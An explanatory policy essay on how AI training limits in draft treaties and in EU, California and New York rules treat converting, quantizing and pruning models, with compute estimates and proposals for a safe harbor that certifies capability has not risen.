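# Exempting model conversion and compression from AI training limits, and certifying that capability has not risen

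## Why would a limit on AI training need to exempt some weight changes?

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist mostly of numbers called weights, which determine what the model computes. Software turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights by multiplication and addition, layer after layer, and turns the result back into text. The largest models have a trillion weights or more.

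Training sets a model's weights. The developer's software runs a batch of text through the model, measures how far the output is from a target, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces it. The software repeats these steps with each new batch. Inference uses the trained model to answer questions and leaves the weights unchanged. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) explains that inference typically only reads the weights from memory, while training also writes new ones.

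Some proposals for international agreements on AI would cap training and leave most inference unrestricted, on the theory that new and more dangerous abilities come mainly from training. Any such agreement has to define training. One definition, the weight-modification test, counts any computation that changes a model's weights as regulated training. As a side effect, it would cover the changes engineers make to shrink a finished model or get it running on a different machine.

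### Conversion, quantization and pruning

Format conversion means rewriting a model's file for other software or hardware. Often only the order and packaging of the values change. Sometimes the new format uses a different type of number, and many weights change in a late decimal place.

Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits, usually by rounding. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so if those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1 and a weight of −0.482 becomes −0.5. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with a trillion weights from about 2,000 gigabytes to about 500.

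Pruning deletes the weights whose removal seems to harm the model least, or sets them to zero. It can remove single weights or larger parts of the model, up to whole layers.

Before quantizing or pruning a model, engineers often run sample text, called calibration data, through it to see which weights its output depends on most.

None of these operations is meant to teach the model anything. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) puts pruned and lower-precision models in a separate class, "Compressed Artifact", and describes them as versions of the original base model. It has another category for techniques that modify no parameters and work only through the model's input. Compression falls outside that category because it changes the weights, so a rule about changed weights would cover it.

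One remedy is a safe harbor, a rule that guarantees an exemption to anyone who meets stated conditions. It would name the eligible transformations (the listed operations) and require that the new model (the derivative) not exceed the capability of the model it came from (the reference model) by more than a stated margin.

### Why drafters look at the weights

The weight-modification test is hard to evade because training has to change the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) makes a related argument about energy. The backward pass through the layers takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. An operator who wants to hide a training run can move that energy use around or train less, but can eliminate the difference only by skipping the weight update,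 and then the model learns nothing.

A rule about changed weights also applies whatever algorithm changed them, whereas a rule against one algorithm encourages people to invent another. Blocking even one algorithm may be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a way to block backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a model's weights, would take 2 to 15 years to develop. It adds that this may be impossible, partly because backpropagation is mathematically similar to other operations.

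An inspector might also be able to detect weight changes as they happen. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests whether physical traces of a computation reveal what a chip is doing. In the configurations it covers, training keeps a distinct signature no matter when in the cycle the weights are updated. Scher and Thiergart suggest a more direct approach: watching a chip's memory for values that keep changing. They rate this as moderately feasible within three years, but say it is unclear how anyone would implement it or how reliable it would be.

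A limit on training can also miss some gains in capability, because a model can get better at a task without any change to its weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a dependable boundary for regulation, as models gain more and more from extra computation at inference time.

Counting how many stored numbers change makes compression look like a much bigger intervention than some kinds of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). Quantizing a model to four bits rounds its weights, and almost none keep their exact value. In a popular, low-compute form of fine-tuning, the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. This can teach the model a new skill without changing any of the original weights.

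### What one draft agreement counts as training

The most detailed text to try this on comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of what such an agreement could look like. The drafters say the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

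Their definition of a training run covers "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" (its weights and similar numbers) by gradient-based methods (the nudging procedure described above) or other search or learning methods. Its examples are pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, large searches over settings that update the parameters, and self-play.

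The limits depend on how much computation a training run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with fractional parts. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training means any training after a model's pre-training, as well as any training of a model that existed before the agreement. Runs above 10^22 FLOP but below these ceilings are allowed under supervision. The developer must report the run beforehand and provide the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must then approve it in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

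Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP.

The draft does not apply the pure weight-modification test, because it requires optimization as well as a change to the weights. Its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" comes closer to that test, since it excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters and gives prompting as the example. The draft does not mention format conversion, quantization or pruning, so the reader has to work out how its general wording applies to them.

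### Does rounding optimize anything?

Format conversion is the easy case. Copying numbers into another layout optimizes nothing.

Plain rounding is nearly as easy. The software replaces each weight with the nearest value that the new format can hold, using no sample text and no feedback on the model's answers. The draft's own examples all involve learning from data or from feedback of some kind, and lawyers commonly read a general phrase in the light of the examples next to it. A determined lawyer could still argue that the nearest value is by definition the one with the smallest rounding error, so the software has "optimized" each weight through a very short search, but that stretches the word a long way. Quantization software often does something more elaborate, however. It splits the weights into blocks, tries several spacings of the permitted values for each block, and keeps the spacing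 with the least error. That is a search in the ordinary sense, and it sets numbers that help to determine what the model computes.

With calibration data, the software can compare a layer's output on sample text before and after rounding, and choose the rounded weights that keep the two as close as possible. Mathematically, this is an optimization problem, since the software varies the weights to minimize the difference between the outputs. The draft's definition doesn't restrict what the process may optimize for, so staying faithful to the old model seems to qualify just as well as scoring higher on an exam.

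On the wording alone, then, the definition probably covers calibrated quantization but not plain rounding. This distinction is odd, because both procedures serve the same purpose and the calibrated one merely does less damage to the model. The drafters may well not have intended it, but an inspector applying the text would still need to know whether each procedure is covered.

A safe harbor exempts anyone who meets its conditions, without an official's approval. Two provisions of the draft look as though they could supply one. Article IV.4 lets the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, authorize carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. The Executive Council, which starts out as the United States and China, can veto them. Compression would easily fit under "other activities",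 but nothing in the article obliges officials to grant a carve-out.

Article IV.5 sets up a whitelist of approved AI techniques. The whitelist applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP, where inspectors use it to check the code of runs that developers have already reported. Adding quantization to the whitelist would let developers use quantization inside a supervised run, but it would not exempt them from reporting the run and waiting for two signatures.

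### How much computation compression takes

In practice the definition hardly matters under this draft, because ordinary compression is far too small to reach the lowest threshold.

Take a model with 10^12 weights, and suppose that an engineer calibrates it on 512 texts of 2,048 tokens each. (A token is a word or a piece of a word. The sample size is an assumption for the sake of the estimate.) That makes about 1.05 million tokens. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so:

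512 × 2,048 tokens × 10^12 weights × 2 operations ≈ 2 × 10^18 FLOP

The lowest threshold, 10^22 FLOP, is about 5,000 times the compute used for calibration. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, calibration would take roughly two minutes, while reaching the threshold would take a week. Plain rounding needs even less compute. At a generous ten operations per weight, the total is 10^13 FLOP, a billionth of the threshold.

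The total stays far below the threshold under several other assumptions. Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, so the estimate is too high for them. If the method also works backwards through the model to measure each weight's importance, the compute triples to about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is still about 1,600 times below the threshold. The draft's counting rule defines FLOP as either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so calibrating in 8-bit arithmetic does not lower the count. If a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, which seems the natural reading, calibrating in 32 bits doubles the total but still leaves it far below the threshold.

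Retraining could reach the threshold. Developers often train a pruned model for a while to recover the quality it lost. At six operations per weight per token (two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass), a model that still has 10^12 weights after pruning crosses 10^22 FLOP at around 1.7 billion tokens, a modest amount of text by the standards of AI training. Such retraining is training by any definition, and an exemption for compression would need to exclude it.

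### Where an exemption would matter

As drafted, the agreement already allows ordinary compression, however "optimizes" is interpreted, because compression uses too little compute to be covered. A safe harbor would matter if a rule had no compute floor, if it added the reference model's training compute to the derivative's, or if the derivative's own legal status were in doubt.

Rules without a floor could easily arise from the machinery of enforcement, even if the treaty itself has one. A monitor that flags changed weights in memory reacts to the change, and the amount of computation behind it may not enter into the matter. Scher and Thiergart also discuss a stricter scheme in which an international authority certifies particular operations, such as running one named model on one type of server, and AI chips refuse to execute anything else. Under that scheme a five-minute file conversion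 would be impossible until somebody had put it on the list. (The draft treaty's own verification article is milder on this point and mentions rerunning declared workloads as one possible check.)

The FLOP thresholds could also be lowered. The draft lets the Director-General change them immediately for thirty days where inaction would pose a security risk, and the Executive Council can keep the change in place after that. The coalition would have a continuing reason to lower them, because Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If the coalition cut the 10^22 threshold at that pace, it would reach the amount of computation used in the calibration run above in a little under eight years. The draft restricts research on algorithms to slow this trend, so it might take much longer. But the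 halt is intended to last decades, and a 5,000-fold margin is not obviously safe over that time.

The draft is unclear about whether compute adds up across training runs. Article IV limits each "training run", but the drafters' notes on the definitions describe the thresholds in terms of the total operations used to train an AI. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, with full approval, and then quantizes it using calibration data. If the quantization counts as its own run, it uses 2 × 10^18 FLOP and needs no permission. If it counts toward the model's total, the sum rises to 5.00002 × 10^23 FLOP, and the developer has to go back to the inspectors. A strict reader could even argue that the quantization is post-training, which has a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, and that the developer has therefore broken the treaty. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this, and one added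 sentence in the draft would prevent it. The EU's AI Act already counts compute cumulatively, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning compute likely counts toward the Act's threshold.

A derivative's legal status is most in doubt when an agreement regulates the model itself as well as its training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, and to regulate those above 10^21. Both thresholds refer to the compute required to develop the system. Suppose someone rounds the weights of a prohibited model, which takes two minutes and 2 × 10^18 FLOP. If the result is the old model in a smaller file, possessing it remains illegal. If it is a new system, only the compute used for rounding counts towards its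 development, so it falls below both thresholds and is legal.

Changing a model's weights also undermines the technical evidence of its identity. Scher and Thiergart write that one way to show that the model in use is the one inspectors tested is to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the weights. If even one weight changes, the hashes no longer match. They also note that it may be hard for records of a model's history to account for the efficiency optimizations that developers apply before deployment. An honest operator who quantizes an approved model therefore has a file that matches nothing on record, and no rule for deciding whether the approval still covers it.

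A safe harbor could settle the operator's position, but only if it treats whether the operation was permitted separately from which controls apply to the resulting model. Exempting the operation without addressing the model would leave the gap in Miotti's treaty open. The exemption would naturally be paired with a rule of inherited status, under which a derivative stays subject to whatever controls applied to its reference model. The operator could then round the weights of an approved model without asking anyone, while a prohibited model would stay prohibited whatever the precision of its weights.

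## How do existing rules treat converted and compressed models?

No adopted rule in the European Union, California or New York appears to contain the full safe harbor, which lists the exempt operations and requires that capability not rise. The treaty drafts by MIRI and by Miotti also lack it. Existing laws contain partial exemptions, but legislators wrote them for another purpose. European and American laws on advanced AI impose duties such as testing and reporting on companies that release powerful models, rather than capping training. For a compressed model, the question is therefore who, if anyone, owes those duties.

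How a rule treats a converted or compressed model depends on whether it exempts an act (rounding the weights), a person (anyone who only modifies somebody else's model) or a result (a model that scores no higher than one already judged safe). So the same four-bit copy can be exempt under one rule and fully regulated under another.

### A developer compressing its own model

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers generally have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", a label for the most capable models, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training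 used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it intends to follow the guidelines.

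The Commission's guidelines name quantization, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and the merging of weights as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model stops and the next begins. They therefore treat a model's life cycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release. A company's four-bit version of its own model is legally the same model. Pruning and format conversion should get the same treatment, since the rule covers "any subsequent development" by the provider.

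Under this rule, a compressed model inherits the status of the original. A company that rounds its model's weights doesn't have to register a new model, but it must keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue to assess the risks. The rule applies regardless of how much the model has changed. A developer who prunes a model and then retrains it for months still has the same model under the rule, so the rule can't help an inspector distinguish compression from training.

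According to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission's April 2025 draft would have treated a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model if the modification used more than a third of the compute that makes a model general-purpose. Under the threshold proposed at the time, that limit was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Calibrated quantization would have used far less, but retraining a pruned model that still had a trillion weights would have exceeded the limit after roughly 500 million tokens. The Commission dropped this test for providers in the July version.

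Compression can also make a model much worse, and its provider may then want it removed from the systemic-risk class. The guidelines let a provider argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP doesn't match the most advanced models. The provider carries the burden of proof and can submit evidence such as benchmark results and the number of parameters, but safeguards against misuse don't count. This procedure might suit a model pruned to a tenth of its size, but the pruned version and the original are supposed to count as one model. The Commission doesn't explain whether a provider could contest the status of one version alone.

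### Somebody else compressing it

Different rules apply when an outsider modifies the model. According to the European Commission, the outsider becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

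For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP. Even the calibration run for a trillion-weight model uses 1/500,000 of that.

Retraining a pruned model would rarely reach the one-third threshold either. The guidelines also count about six operations per weight per token, so training P weights on D tokens takes 6 × P × D operations. If an outsider prunes half the weights and retrains the rest on T tokens, the retraining takes 6 × (P/2) × T operations. That exceeds a third of the original training compute only if T is more than two-thirds of D. Few people would prune a model if they then had to retrain it on two-thirds as much text as the original developer used.

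The Commission chose a relative threshold because modifying a larger model takes more compute. Training on the same documents takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters, so a fixed threshold would treat the two cases differently. The Commission also reasons that a modification large enough to meet the threshold could create systemic risks that the original provider could not have foreseen. It concedes that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

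The April draft also used fixed amounts of compute here, and it had another rule for models that started below the systemic-risk threshold. If the original training and the modification together used more than 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would become the provider of a model with systemic risk. For example, if the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and an outsider added 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the April rule would apply to the outsider. Under the July criterion, the outsider has no obligations because the modification used only 22 percent of the original compute.

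Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. The law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases from the firm's experience in which fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset quickly had a material effect on what a model could do, using far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities. A better test might combine the compute figure with an assessment of whether the modification has created or worsened a risk.

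The one-third criterion is close to unusable in an agreement that limits training, because it exempts both quantization and a short fine-tuning run that teaches the model something dangerous. A safe harbor has to exempt the first without exempting the second.

It is a little unclear how firm the criterion is. Under the guidelines, it only helps indicate whether a change is significant, which is the real standard, so a modification that uses little compute but has a large effect could in principle still count. However, the European Commission tells modifiers in its answers to common questions that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the compute. A company that quantizes models is safe on either reading, but one that fine-tunes them might not be.

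The rules are less settled for modifications below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, finds nothing in the Act or the guidelines on who is responsible for the compliance of such modifications. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a model with systemic risk, rounds its weights to four bits and posts the result online. Under the exemption, the hobbyist isn't a provider. The original developer still has duties for its own model, but the life-cycle rule covers only what the developer does or what others do on its behalf, so the status of the compressed file is unclear.

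Above the threshold, a modified model keeps the original's systemic-risk status. An outsider who becomes its provider takes on the duties for systemic-risk models, because the Commission presumes that the modified model is as capable as the original.

### Whether the original compute still counts

DLA Piper reads the guidelines as going further, requiring anyone who quantizes or distills a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP to count the compute used to train the original. On this reading, the smaller version remains a general-purpose model. If that is correct, the EU avoids the loophole that rounding creates in Miotti's treaty.

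The guidelines support this reading for quantization only by inference, since they never state that a quantized model carries the original's compute. For a provider's own quantized version, this follows from the life-cycle rule, because the two versions count as one model whose training compute is unchanged. For other versions, the best support is an annex on estimating compute, where the European Commission explains that when a developer builds a model from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the new model's cumulative total. Its examples are merging or averaging several models and starting a training run from old weights. A quantized model consists almost entirely of another model's rounded weights, so it is hard to see why it should be treated more leniently than a merged one.

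The annex applies the cumulative total to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, but for other models it counts the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". The original training run updated the parameters of the outsider's rounded copy if the copy is the same model, but arguably did not if the copy is a new one. DLA Piper's conclusion concerns the lower threshold for these other models, where the text is least clear.

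On distillation the guidelines contradict the law firm. The compute used to train the parent model need not be included in the cumulative total. The developer counts the training of the new model and, if the parent generated training text that isn't publicly accessible, the compute spent on generating it, including any samples thrown away. A distilled model can therefore end up below 10^25 FLOP even though its parent was far above. (If the same provider owns both, the life-cycle rule may still treat them as one model, and the Commission doesn't reconcile the two passages.)

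The July document was a draft approved for adoption, and another version followed in November 2025. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary by a legal scholar at the University of Trento, describes the same life-cycle rule for quantization, one-third criterion and fallback thresholds. Nothing in the summary suggests that the Commission added an explicit rule on the compute of quantized models.

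### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The closest thing to a non-increase condition is in the code of practice that accompanies the Act. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply. Appendix 2 of its part on the most capable models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a company compare a model with one that has already been dealt with.

The company first needs a "safe reference model". The label applies to one risk at a time, so a model could serve as the reference for cyberattacks without being one for biological weapons. It has to meet these conditions:

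1. The model was on the market before the chapter came out. Alternatively, it has completed the chapter's full risk assessment, with the risks judged acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The company knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for the company's own models, and for any other model if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
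3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The first condition allows any model released before the chapter to be a reference without going through the assessment, as long as nobody has a good reason to think it dangerous.

A second model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference under these conditions:

1. The company doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
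2. On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of both general ability and abilities relevant to the risk, every score is equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has risen.

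The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it doesn't know about the reference. Working out how small a difference such benchmarks can detect is a separate statistical problem.

Suppose a company has assessed its 16-bit model and wants to treat the four-bit version as similarly safe. The four-bit version will often meet the benchmark condition, because rounding tends to reduce a model's accuracy. The other conditions cover more than ability. If the company knows that rounding has weakened the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, the four-bit version may fail them even if every score went down. The smaller file might also create a new route to harm because it can run on cheaper machines. The chapter lists scalability, methods of distribution and vulnerability to theft among the possible sources of risk. A safe harbor based only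 on capability could therefore exempt models that carry these other risks.

A company gets modest relief for a similarly safe model. It doesn't have to bring in the qualified independent evaluators that are normally required, but it still has to do its own evaluation. The appendix refers to "exempted and/or reduced" parts of the risk assessment, which suggests that some of this internal work can be lighter too. The company also makes the comparison itself, which may be tolerable for the 5 to 15 large companies the chapter's chairs had in mind when drafting, but less so for the many people who compress models at home.

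A reference model can lose its status, for instance if it proves more dangerous than its developer believed. The company then has six months either to find another safe reference model or to complete everything it had skipped. Appendix 2 doesn't require it to withdraw the second model in the meantime. Six months is reasonable for catching up on paperwork and testing, but it would be too long under a treaty meant to contain dangerous models, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them.

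Appendix 2 does not list which operations qualify. A model that meets the conditions qualifies whether the company rounded the reference model's weights or trained a new model from scratch. This works in a code about the risks of released models. In a treaty that limits training, a non-increase condition without a list would exempt even an enormous training run, as long as the new model was no better than an existing one. The developer would gain experience with large training runs and a second set of weights to build on, and inspectors could not tell whether the run was legal until it ended.

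### California and New York

California's legislature passed a rule of inherited status in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It would have regulated "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would also have regulated "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, and copies subjected to "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". Quantization and pruning fit that last description well. Developers could not have released a covered model or a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties. Fine-tuning a copy with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million,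 would have created a new covered model.

SB 1047 covered derivative models without requiring proof that they were harmless. It also didn't require permission to modify a model, so an operator could quantize one freely.

The law that California adopted a year later, SB 53, has no category for derivatives. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer who compresses its own frontier model therefore can't reset the count. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but the law doesn't define "substantially modified". Rounding a model's weights probably wouldn't qualify, but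 removing half its layers might.

SB 53 probably doesn't apply to an outsider who only rounds the weights of a downloaded model. Its duties fall on a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and rounding weights isn't training in any ordinary sense. European rules have a similar gap. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, and if a small model is trained on a large one's answers, only the small model's own compute would seem to count.

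The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distilled models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and to any model distilled from one of these if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The June wording is therefore a useful example of how to cover distilled models, but it may not reflect what New York now requires.

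The June wording had no matching clause for quantization. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one. A calibrated quantization run that takes two minutes on 16 H100 chips costs a few dollars, so it would fall below the cost threshold even if it counted as distillation. A lawyer might argue that it does, since the software uses the original model's output as a target.

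### A fixed list or an expert's judgment

American health-privacy law offers a more complete model for a safe harbor, and uses the same term. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals and insurers may do with patients' records. The restrictions no longer apply once the records are de-identified, which a hospital can do in two ways.

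One way is for the hospital to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, most geographic details and every date more specific than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information, alone or combined with other information, to identify a patient. If it meets both conditions, the records are exempt, and nobody has to estimate the chance that a patient could be recognized.

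The other way is to hire an expert with suitable statistical knowledge, who must determine that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the methods and results. The hospital can then keep details that it would have had to delete under the list.

Applied to AI models, the first design would exempt an operator who used a listed operation and didn't know of any rise in capability. An inspector would mainly have to check what the operator did. The second would exempt a model that a qualified evaluator had tested and found no more capable than the original, whatever the operation. Appendix 2 of the EU code resembles the second, except that the company does the evaluation itself.

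The no-actual-knowledge proviso would work badly under AI training limits, because a developer has much more to gain from a model that has secretly improved than a hospital has from records that secretly identify its patients. The developer can most easily avoid knowing about an improvement by not testing for one. A treaty could require a basic set of tests before the operator may rely on the list, or withdraw the exemption as soon as anyone finds an improvement, whether or not the operator knew.

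HIPAA also lets the hospital choose between the list and the expert. The safe harbor proposed for training limits requires both a listed operation and a finding that capability has not risen, so it is stricter than either HIPAA route. It would be slower and more expensive, but working tests would stop a more capable model even if the list were wrong. A flawed test would also do less damage if the list admitted only operations that rarely improve a model.

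## Which operations could go on the list?

We can sort most of the candidates by whether the model still produces exactly the same output for every input afterwards, and whether the operation uses any data besides the weights.

If an operation leaves the function the model computes unchanged, the model's abilities also stay the same and don't need testing. If it changes the function without using data, the model gets no new information from outside, so any improvement would be accidental. Operations that use data to change the function need the most scrutiny, because training does the same.

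A data-free method can still be influenced by data through the choice of its settings. An operator could run the method with a thousand different settings, test each resulting model and keep the best one. Choosing one model out of a thousand adds only about ten bits of information (2^10 is 1,024), so the gain in capability would probably be small. A safe harbor could prevent this kind of selection by fixing the settings in advance.

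### Format conversion

A converter that copies every weight bit for bit into a new file layout is exact and uses no data. Changing the number type takes more care. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) describes BF16, the 16-bit type that most recent language models use. It has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and seven for the mantissa (its digits). The 32-bit type FP32 also has eight exponent bits but has 23 mantissa bits, so software can widen a weight from BF16 to FP32 by adding sixteen zeros to the end of the mantissa, which leaves the value unchanged.

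FP16, another 16-bit type, has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, so it is more precise than BF16 but covers a much smaller range. A BF16 weight converts exactly if its absolute value is between about 0.0000076 and 65,000. Smaller weights can lose digits, those below about 0.00000003 become zero, and larger ones overflow. The conversion can therefore be exact for one model and inexact for another. The operator can check by converting the file back to BF16 and counting the weights that differ from the original.

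"The same function" has to refer to the weights and the formula that uses them, because a rule requiring identical outputs on every machine would disqualify even plain copying. Chips round their intermediate results, and two chips may add the same numbers in different orders, so an unmodified copy can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

A model's files contain more than weights. VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a four-bit version of a 2.8-trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes with a configuration file and default sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. Many releases also include a template, which wraps the user's text in the markers the model expects and can contain instructions. Someone could convert the weights perfectly but add an instruction to reason step by step, and the model might then do better on exams.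 *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* treats stored system prompts (standing instructions to a model) as persistent changes to the system, even though they don't change the weights. A listing for format conversion should therefore require the operator to carry over templates and settings unchanged, or to declare any differences.

### Lossless compression

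Lossless compression makes the file smaller and restores every bit when the model runs. Zhang and colleagues' method, DFloat11, compresses the exponent of each BF16 weight. The exponent's eight bits allow 256 values, but only around 40 occur in the models the researchers examined, and a few of those account for most of the weights, so the exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information on average.

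Entropy coding gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. Suppose the weights use only four exponents, which occur in a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of them. A fixed-length code needs two bits per exponent, while the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 need 1.75 bits on average. No code is the beginning of another, so a decoder can split the string 0100111 in only one way, into 0, 10, 0 and 111.

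DFloat11 compresses the exponents like this and leaves the sign and mantissa as they are, since those contain almost no waste. Each weight then takes about 11 bits instead of 16. The memory needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, falls by 32 percent, from 811.71 to 551.22 gigabytes, and the smallest saving in the comparison is 30 percent. While the model runs, the software rebuilds the BF16 weights of each block of layers just before using them and then discards them. Zhang and colleagues report that the outputs are bit-for-bit identical to the original model's.

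Repeatedly rebuilding and discarding a model's weights belongs on any list of exempt operations, though an automatic monitor could flag it by mistake. Scher and Thiergart suggest watching memory for values that keep changing, which might flag a chip that does this all day even though the model never changes.

### Pruning with and without a proof

Pruning can be exact too, if the part that goes never affects the output. Take a network with one input x, always between 0 and 1, and two units that output zero whenever their sum is negative:

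A = max(0, 2x + 1)

B = max(0, x − 3)

output = 3A + 5B

For any x from 0 to 1, x − 3 is negative, so B is always zero. Deleting B and its weights leaves the output at 6x + 3, as before. This exact match depends on the stated range of inputs. If x could be 4, B would be 1, and the full network would output 32 while the pruned one would output 27.

In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) automate this for networks built from such units. An optimization program searches all valid inputs for one that switches a given unit on. If it proves that none exists, the unit can be removed. In this way, the researchers removed about 20 percent of the units and 40 percent of the connections from networks that recognize handwritten digits. The method first runs the training images through the network to rule out units that the images switch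 on. This saves time but can't change which units the program proves removable, so an operation can use data without the data affecting its result.

The networks were tiny, with at most two layers of 800 units or five layers of 100. Recent language models are much larger, and most use smoother units that hardly ever output exactly zero, so exact pruning of this kind will probably remove very little from them.

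Nearly all practical pruning is approximate, even when its developers call it lossless. Serra and colleagues note that researchers have used "lossless" both for networks that compute the same function and for networks whose overall accuracy is no worse. These differ because a pruned model can match the original's average score while giving different answers to many of the questions. A treaty should therefore use "exact" for the stricter meaning, as Serra and colleagues prefer.

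The simplest approximate method, magnitude pruning, sets the weights nearest to zero to exactly zero. Pruning half of the weights 0.9, −0.02, 0.4 and 0.05 leaves 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. The method needs no data, but it assumes that small weights don't matter. If the 0.05 usually multiplies an input of 100, it contributes 5 to the sum, whereas a weight of 0.9 with an input of 0.1 contributes 0.09. Methods that account for input size have to run sample data through the model.

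### Removing experts

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token and weights their outputs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Deleting half the experts nearly halves the model's size.

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, choose which experts to delete by running calibration text through the model and giving each expert a score:

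score = average of (router weight × size of the expert's output), over the tokens for which the router picked that expert

Suppose the router picks one expert for only two tokens, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and output sizes of 4 and 2. The products are 2 and 0.6, so the expert's score is their average, 1.3. Another expert handles a thousand tokens but averages 0.2. The method deletes the second expert because it contributes less per token it handles. The model is not retrained afterward, and the router picks the next-best expert wherever it would have picked the deleted one.

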